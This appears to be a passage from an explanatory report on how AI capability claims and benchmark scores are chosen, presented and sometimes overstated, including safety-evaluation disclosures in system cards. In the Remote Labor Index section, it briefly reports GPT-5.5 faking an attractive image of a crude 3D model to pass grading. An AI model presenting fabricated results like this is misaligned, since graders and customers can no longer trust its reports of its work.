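An outdated test does little harm if readers know which model it covers, but it can mislead them when authors make a class-level claim, a conclusion about "AI" or "LLMs" in general drawn from tests of particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts make such a claim. This estimate corrects for errors by their software, which missed about a quarter of the class-level claims in abstracts that people had also checked. The correction depends on human judgment, and using one coder's labels or the other's would give 50.2% or 58.6%. Without the correction, the odds of an abstract making such a claim rose by about 23% a year.

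Claims about a whole class of AI systems can overstate or understate what those systems can do. "AI shows promise in tutoring" may overstate what most products can do if researchers tested only the best one. "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" understates what AI can do if researchers tested a cheap model and a better one would have passed. Because the best available models keep improving, general claims of failure go out of date faster than general claims of success.

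Authors may write this way to attract attention, but they may also believe that their model is typical or be following the usual style for abstracts. Some broad claims are reasonable, since the 52.5% includes papers that tested many leading models as well as papers that tested a single weak one.

Readers often cannot correct for the problem. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and it can change the result considerably. Only 21.2% of 524 full texts on such models stated whether the mode was on, as did 2.2% of abstracts.

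Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, used or reported its settings inadequately, and drew a conclusion about a whole class of models without comparing the tested model with people. Although outdated or poorly described tests are common, only 8.9% of papers in fields where readers would expect a human comparison had all of these faults.

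### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Reasoning is the limitation that researchers study most, according to Kostikova and colleagues, and in June 2025 it became the subject of an unusually public dispute. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly hard versions of four kinds of puzzle. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Even when the researchers supplied the solution method, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the findings.

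Most of the experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 because researchers could read those models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own models. Researchers chose the models because of this difference in access, not because of price or because they wanted a model to fail.

The argument centred on the Tower of Hanoi. The player has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks, and must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first has to move the *n* − 1 disks above it out of the way. After moving the largest disk, the player moves the others back on top of it. The number of moves, M, is therefore

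M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

which works out at 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. Every extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, and Shojaee and colleagues asked for every move. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, estimated that each move takes about ten tokens.

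| Disks | Moves needed | Approximate tokens | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with less room for working |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

The output limit explains why no model could write out the answer for 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version. But it doesn't explain why accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models also made mistakes long before they could have run out of space. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

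In a corrected version, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and argues that models cut long answers short even when they have room. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete answer, but not a wrong move at step 40.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk puzzle. In a small number of trials, nearly all succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The models could evidently produce the method, even if they could not carry it out step by step themselves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

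In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed the need for long answers. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, so output length was not the whole cause of the difficulty.

The critics had a stronger objection to River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and marked every answer as a failure. They later removed these cases, but in their reply to critics they wrote that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" at that size, without calling the cases impossible.

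"The Illusion of Thinking" also reported that the models it tested mostly failed the river-crossing puzzle with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had little difficulty with three pairs, and it reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, which can be solved, but in very few ways. The early failures on this puzzle therefore seem specific to particular models rather than common to reasoning models.

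Small errors can add up to what looks like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of a perfect answer is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and almost zero for ten. The model is as accurate on each move with ten disks as with five, but ten disks require far more moves.

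Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it still collapsed at eight disks. But errors do not have to be random to accumulate. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent mistakes fit the data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies inside the model build up over a long, repetitive task until they are large enough to produce a wrong answer. In a simple case of their formula, with two main directions in which the model can go wrong, accuracy on a task of length c is

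a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c<sup>2</sup>))

where r reflects how much noise each token adds. If r is 0.000025, accuracy is 98% at a length of 100, 63% at 200, 22% at 400 and 4% at 1,000. The general formula fitted most of their results from about 200,000 prompts, though it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested, and the paper discloses this.

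If Raju and Netrapalli are right, the Tower of Hanoi mainly measures how long a model can follow a procedure without making a mistake. That is a real limit, but it is much narrower than the title *The Illusion of Thinking* implies, and it matters less when a model can write a program to do the work. Lawsen also overstated the case against the paper by blaming the results primarily on the design of the experiment, because the design does not explain the early failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

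Tests of newer models have not settled the argument. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but also Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was by then more than a year old. Accuracy still fell steeply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. Utsho and colleagues expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually, so they conclude that today's reasoning models rely on brittle shortcuts. Yet in their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, small errors at each step produce a sharp drop, and the formula would apply equally to a person who knew the method and occasionally slipped. They also define the point of collapse as the place where accuracy falls fastest, so even a gradual decline would have one.

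## How do developers choose and present benchmark scores when they announce a model?

A developer announcing a model has usually picked the benchmarks, run the model on them and drawn the chart itself. Each step gives it a chance to raise the headline score without changing the model or publishing a false number. Most of these choices are reasonable, since somebody has to decide how long a model may think and which tools it may use. They lead to overstatement when readers misinterpret the score, for example as the result of a single attempt or the performance of the version on sale.

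### Which benchmarks to show

Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, counted fourteen benchmarks in the table Anthropic posted when it launched that model in November 2026. Developers have less room to pick favourable benchmarks when they report fourteen than when they report three, but they have many more to choose from, and their models have different strengths.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single ability score and used it to predict results on individual benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Anthropic would therefore look stronger in a table of coding tests and Google in a table of image tests, even if both companies reported every score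 correctly.

Omissions are hard to document because developers rarely publish the tests they left out. Some launch tables do include unflattering results. In August 2026, xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6 compared four models on ten benchmarks, and rivals had the best score on seven of them. xAI used each rival's best available result, regardless of who had run the test. *The table was honest*, a blog post from Onyx Digital Intelligence, began as a search for cherry-picking. Readers could have looked up the rivals' scores anyway, so xAI may have had little to gain by hiding them.

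### How many attempts to allow, and how to draw the chart

xAI had been less generous in February 2025, when it advertised Grok 3 as the "world's smartest AI". It published a chart of scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, which included results for Grok 3 under a rule called cons@64, short for "consensus at 64". The model answers each question 64 times, and only its most common answer counts. For o3-mini-high, a rival from OpenAI, xAI left the consensus score off the chart and showed only the single-attempt score.

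Consensus, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, can raise a score a great deal. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 15% of the time. With one attempt, it will probably fail. In 64 attempts, it will give the right answer about 26 times and the most common wrong one about ten times, so the right answer will nearly always be the most common. Consensus lowers the score only on questions where the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

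The order changes when every model gets one attempt. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports scores of 77.3 for Grok 3, 82 for Grok 3 mini and 86.6 for o3-mini-high. The o3-mini-high score comes from MathArena, an outside testing site, but the Grok scores, which undercut xAI's chart, come from xAI's own announcement.

LatestLY reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the criticism "Completely Wrong" and said that xAI had used the same method as OpenAI. OpenAI had published similar charts, but they compared only its own models, according to a news report reposted by Kowatek. Applying a scoring rule unevenly in such a chart can exaggerate a company's progress, and in xAI's chart it also created a lead over a competitor.

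Some faults in charts look like ordinary mistakes. In June 2026, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures in which it had written "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and their scores can differ by a few points.

### How much thinking time and software to give

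In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. After the model's public release in 2025, Epoch AI tested it independently and found that it solved about 10%, Dataconomy reported. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said at the announcement that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computation for each question. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's result.

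Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed more computation, or tested a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested o3 before its release, said every version on sale used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had adapted the released model for everyday use and speed. OpenAI's 25% score may well have been accurate for the system it tested in December, but customers could not buy that system.

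The set-up can greatly affect a model's score, as it did with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could write and run Python code. Epoch AI got 11% with its own software, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post. OpenAI's figure may be nearer to what a skilled user could achieve, and Epoch AI's may be low because its set-up didn't bring out the model's full ability. Tests of dangerous abilities have the same ambiguity, but there a developer may prefer a low score.

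OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. As a result, many contributing mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's funding. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

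In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch AI should have insisted on openness with its contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI denied using them to guide o3's development.

The settings and the change of model could explain the whole gap between the published scores without a leak. Comparing o3's score on the 50 withheld problems with its score on the rest would be a direct check. But a 25% score on 50 problems has a standard error of about six points, so the comparison would detect only a large advantage.

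Running a model at a higher effort setting also costs more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its highest effort setting on an index combining several tests, the best of 74 models. Each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54, and the model wrote 275 million tokens in total, compared with a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Customers who choose a cheaper setting should not expect the same score.

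Effort settings are hard to match across companies. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the previous version, Fable 5.1, it compared that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" with Grok 4.6 at "high". Maximum effort doesn't always give the best score. Anthropic noted in its June corrections that Fable 5 had performed best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at high effort, not at maximum effort as first stated. When a developer tries several settings and reports the best score, that score may be high by luck.

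### Which rival to compare with, and who runs it

Comparisons between companies often combine scores from tests that each company ran on its own model. R&D World (2026) assembled such a table from the companies' documents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 84.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4. Each company supplied its own model's score, and OpenAI used Codex CLI, its own coding software. These figures don't show whether Fable 5 would keep its 0.9-point lead if both models used the same software.

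Mythos 5 scored 88.0 on the same benchmark, which would extend Anthropic's lead to 4.6 points. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic restricts access to it. In the public version, Fable, a safety filter sometimes interrupts a task and switches it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, lowering Fable's score.

Outside testers have to decide how to count the questions that Fable 5 refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures. The first method measures what a customer gets with the substitute switched on, and the second measures what Fable 5 does alone.

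Who grades the work can matter even more. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as product designs and advertisements, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 with high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

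Earlier in 2026, the index's creators had tested an older set of models. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Human evaluators at Scale Labs, the center's partner, had graded the work. The center also built an automated judge, which it adjusted to agree with human grades for older models. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

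| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the picture is fake, and current AI agents are poor at using 3D software. Anthropic's 41.3% is therefore comparable with the earlier 15.8% only if human graders assessed both.

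The set-up needs to match as well. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on each project and other models $50, because at its higher prices Fable would otherwise have run out of money before it finished. The center also added a second agent that criticizes the work and sends it back for revision. These improvements in testing may account for some of the rise from 2.5%, the best agent's score when the index began. The center has no model to sell, so generous settings are not in themselves a sign of commercial bias.

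A different choice of tasks can make the same models look less capable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Qiu and colleagues also used to rank abstracts by boldness.

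In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes. Users were puzzled because the model they could use seemed worse than some ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report. Meta had entered a version customized to please the voters. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customized, and that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They then added the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

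Meta had tested many other versions too. A developer could test variants under anonymous names and make only one public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sampled the site's contests from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private Meta variants, all from March, just before the Llama 4 launch. It found another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten private variants on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS replaced Meta's name with "one provider".

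Developers also received unequal amounts of data from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in as many as 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the startup Reka. Companies that connected their own models to the site could keep every request users sent to those models, while developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often get only a fifth of the requests.

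Training on leaderboard data can improve a model's results on similar questions. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of this data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions similar to those on the leaderboard. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained without leaderboard data and 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the mixture. The gains did not carry over much to other tasks, which suggests that the model had mostly adapted to the kind of request found on the leaderboard.

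Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. The paper discloses that many of its researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena also objected that the training result does not show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge.

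One disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. Arena said open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting 8.8%. Singh and colleagues had reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and counted other open-weight models separately. Together the two groups made up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena said in its first reply that it published only the scores of models that companies released. Willison was disappointed because this left out the main problem. If a company can test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score, the published score is still the best of dozens.

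### How much does picking the best score add?

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score has a standard error of s, the typical size of its chance error. The variants may also share some luck, for example because they all answer the same questions. The score of variant i is then

S<sub>i</sub> = μ + s(√r · Z + √(1 − r) · e<sub>i</sub>)

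where Z is the shared luck, e<sub>i</sub> is the variant's own luck, and r is the correlation between any two scores. Z and all the e<sub>i</sub> are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Shared luck raises or lowers every score equally, so it cannot change which variant wins, and over many repetitions it averages zero. The winner is simply the variant with the largest e<sub>i</sub>. On average its score is too high by

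E[S<sub>max</sub>] − μ = s · √(1 − r) · m<sub>N</sub>

where m<sub>N</sub> is the average of the largest of N independent normal values. For 27 variants, the chance that all of them fall below a value x is Φ(x)<sup>27</sup>, where Φ(x) is the chance that one does. That chance reaches one half when x is about 1.95. The average is slightly higher, about 2.0.

With a standard error of five points, the expected excess is:

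| Variants tested | r = 0 | r = 0.56 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 7.5 | 3.6 |

The first ten variants account for most of the excess. On Chatbot Arena, r should be close to zero, because different visitors vote on different variants.

Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depended on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. Arena's own simulation, based on real data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives almost exactly the same gain for a standard error of five points, so Arena's figure is more believable.

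When scores are close together, even a small gain can raise a model's rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped. Those margins imply standard errors of about ten points, so two equally good models would differ by about 12 points on average, which supports Arena's point. But a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places by luck.

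Arena also argues that the bias fades as new people vote. If every vote counts equally, 2,000 new votes will halve the average excess in a score based on 2,000 pre-launch votes. For developers that had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. This should help later readers, but the developer will probably have announced its ranking before those votes come in.

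Real variants differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, makes the fair objection that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. If the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of five points, as large as the measurement error, the best of 27 would score about 14 points above the average variant, and half of that lead would be real. In another test, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap may also have been real.

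But the better variant may be better only at winning votes, as Maverick's customized version seems to have been. A company that enters 27 variants also has an advantage over one that enters a single model, even if their models are equally good on average.

### Are small leads real?

On an ordinary benchmark, every variant answers the same questions, so chance affects their scores more similarly. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied how much this reduces the advantage of private testing. They used the 27 Meta variants as a reference but noted that Meta tested them on a different kind of leaderboard.

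They started with a simpler question, whether each model on the Open LLM Leaderboard had a statistically reliable lead over the model ranked just below it. The data covered 395 models and 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. For each pair they calculated

z = difference in score / standard error of the difference

A one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a z of at least 1.64. Only three of the 394 leads passed, even before Yang and Chen made any allowance for private testing. The median z was 0.17. In a typical pair, one model might lead by 0.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2.

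When a developer announces first place on the strength of a tiny lead, the lead is often too small to show that its model is better than the runner-up. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the two models are equally good, either. With hundreds of models on one scale, neighbours are bound to have close scores, but the first and hundredth may still differ clearly.

Private testing can determine whether the few larger leads are statistically supported. The third-ranked model's lead is no longer supported if the developer tried as few as three variants. The top model's lead, with a z of 2.61, remains supported only if the variants' scores were strongly correlated (at least 0.69 or 0.85, depending on how many sources of uncertainty the calculation includes). On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead with a z of 3.01 remained supported under every adjustment shown.

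Outsiders do not know how strongly the scores of a model's versions are correlated, and they can easily estimate the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen trained several versions of one model and tested them on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). Across all the questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But the leaderboard gives the two benchmark scores equal weight, and the GSM8K score is much noisier, so GSM8K caused 91% of the chance variation in the average despite having less than a tenth of the questions. The versions' results were much less correlated on GSM8K, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46.

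With 27 variants and a standard error of five points, the excess would be 3.2 points if the correlation were 0.90 and 7.3 points if it were 0.46. The estimate also depends on what is treated as random. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92.

Nobody outside the company knows the number of variants either, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a lead could withstand at each possible correlation, rather than try to correct the published score. In their example, a lead might withstand up to 17 variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56, but it would fail if the developer had tested 27. Readers can use this calculation to judge a claim, but it cannot show how many variants the developer tested.

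### Do developers score higher on the benchmarks they publicize?

Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that models look more capable on the benchmarks their developers publicize than on others. Such a gap would be expected if developers tuned their models for well-known benchmarks or published only favourable results.

Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that

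score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicized with ten that they had not. All 19 dated from 2024 or later, which kept the two groups similar in difficulty. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicized group, equivalent to between two and three months of progress at the best models' rate of about 0.55 units a year. The researchers then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, above the usual 0.05 threshold for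 statistical significance.

This is useful evidence against very large inflation across the industry, but weaker evidence against a modest effect, because the difference went in the predicted direction and 19 benchmarks are too few to detect a small difference reliably.

Ho and colleagues could also have missed selective reporting because they counted a benchmark as publicized if any of eight developers had ever reported a score on it. Suppose one company publishes its coding results and omits its image results, while another does the opposite. Both benchmarks would count as publicized for both companies, and each company's weak results would partly offset its strong ones. A more precise test would compare each model's scores on the benchmarks in its launch post with its scores on those its developer left out.

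Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent settings. A developer that allowed its model 64 attempts at launch would gain no advantage from that in Epoch's tests. The comparison is therefore better at detecting models tuned for particular benchmarks than at detecting favorable test conditions.

The method could miss even tuning if every developer did it, because it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the same scores it uses to estimate capability. If special training made every model perform on one benchmark as if it were 0.3 units more capable, the method could fit the scores equally well by treating the benchmark as 0.3 units easier, and the models would not look inflated. The paper discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models are among those in the data, funded the work and employs two of its authors.

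## Do system cards understate dangerous capabilities?

A developer may want the same system card to show a high score for coding, which helps sell the model, and a low score for help with biological weapons, because a high score there could lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release.

Safeguards also make a product worse for honest customers. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

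Governments can do developers much more harm. RTHK's *Moonshot hits AI mark with Kimi K3 launch* (2026) notes that the US government abruptly withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after Anthropic launched them in June 2026. An emergency export-control directive citing national security barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone to comply. It has since released successors. Whatever prompted the directive, other developers could see that a government might force them to withdraw a model it thought too dangerous.

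*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that commercial pressure already leads developers to design their own safety tests to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It relies largely on comparisons with industries such as aviation, drugs and finance, so it gives a reason to expect understatement but does not measure it.

### From a test to "does not reach the threshold"

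A developer first writes a policy describing which abilities would require stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined such policies from twelve developers. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

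Developers cannot safely test whether a model would help novices make a weapon by having them try. They use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and have to judge how much a good written answer would help someone working in a laboratory.

The developer then decides how hard to try. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

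P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model with a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, but a developer that allows only one attempt will usually record a failure. Anthropic at one stage planned to count a task as passed if the model completed it once in ten tries, because a 10% success rate can probably be improved without much trouble.

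The developer then compares the model's score with that of human experts or with a score it has chosen as a warning level. When the test is small, this comparison depends heavily on chance. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If the warning level for such a test were 80%, a model that would answer 85% of the questions correctly in the long run would still have a more than one-in-five chance of scoring below it.

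The statement "the model does not reach the threshold" is a judgement based on the combined results of several tests. A model may score above the warning level on one test and below it on two others, while a fourth test is too easy to tell strong models apart. People who want to launch the model may have a say in the judgement.

It is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one, because a single convincing success shows the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or stopped too soon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the field's unsolved problems. A developer that rules out a dangerous ability therefore needs to show how thoroughly it tested for it.

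### Do the results support the conclusions?

An outside critic argued in 2025 that evaluation reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly failed to support the companies' safety claims. The critic said the reports presented strong model results alongside reassuring conclusions, with little explanation of how the results led to those conclusions.

In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI placed its models "on the cusp" of the High threshold for biology, but not over it. The report gave results for four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as nearly saturated, meaning scores had little room left to rise. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

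On their face, these results suggest that the dangerous ability is present. OpenAI's conclusion could still be right, because a novice needs more than correct written answers to grow and handle a pathogen. But OpenAI did not make that argument in the report or say what result would have changed its mind.

Anthropic's conclusion about hacking in the Claude 4 report has a similar gap. Anthropic treated two groups of tests as its main indicators of catastrophic risk. In the first, Claude Opus 4 solved two of four challenges on simulated networks, while the earlier Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. For the second, which used three larger simulated networks, Anthropic gave no scores for Opus 4 and wrote only that it generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three.

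Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not have dangerous hacking abilities. That may well have been true, since a catastrophic attack would probably require much more than solving a medium-difficulty exercise. But the new model had improved on both groups of tests, and readers could not tell how much further it would have to improve for Anthropic to conclude otherwise.

Neither case proves that the company understated what its model could do, because a conclusion can be correct even if the argument for it is missing. These companies also published enough for a critic to find the gaps. Meta, by contrast, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking risks but did not release the results.

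### What the 2025 reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* checked the chemical and biological tests in the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, settled their disagreements with a third, and invited the companies' safety teams to object. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each developer had met at least partly:

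| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three developers, so developers could evidently have published much of the missing information. None of them met the other seven. They printed no sample questions, did not fully describe their elicitation, and did not specify what concrete results would have contradicted their conclusions.

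That last omission also makes the incentive explanation harder to test. If developers nudge results to stay below a threshold, scores should bunch just under it, and few should land just above. Outsiders can look for this pattern only if developers publish numerical thresholds and explain how the results combine. Anthropic published warning levels for individual tests, but not how many of them a model would have to pass before the overall conclusion changed.

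A count of criteria measures only disclosure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers could present complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous test. However, two findings in the STREAM comparison are relevant to whether system cards understate dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of a virology test from the research group SecureBio in which each question has a single correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on a harder version, in which they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version did not show this improvement, perhaps because it was nearly saturated.

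OpenAI probably did not choose the easier format to hide anything. It had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder one only after OpenAI's report came out. The easier format also produced a higher score, which made the model look more dangerous.

The Gemini report reflects worse on its developer. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six biological and chemical tests, but not with people. When the STREAM comparison added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison is biased in Gemini's favor because the experts had answered the harder version of the test.

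Developers often compare their models with people when advertising them, so it is suspicious that Google omitted this comparison where it would have been alarming. But this is only one omission, and Google also gave margins of error for its virology results, which the others did not. All three reports date from spring 2025 and came from companies that disclosed more than most, so the counts cannot describe the industry in 2026.

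### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

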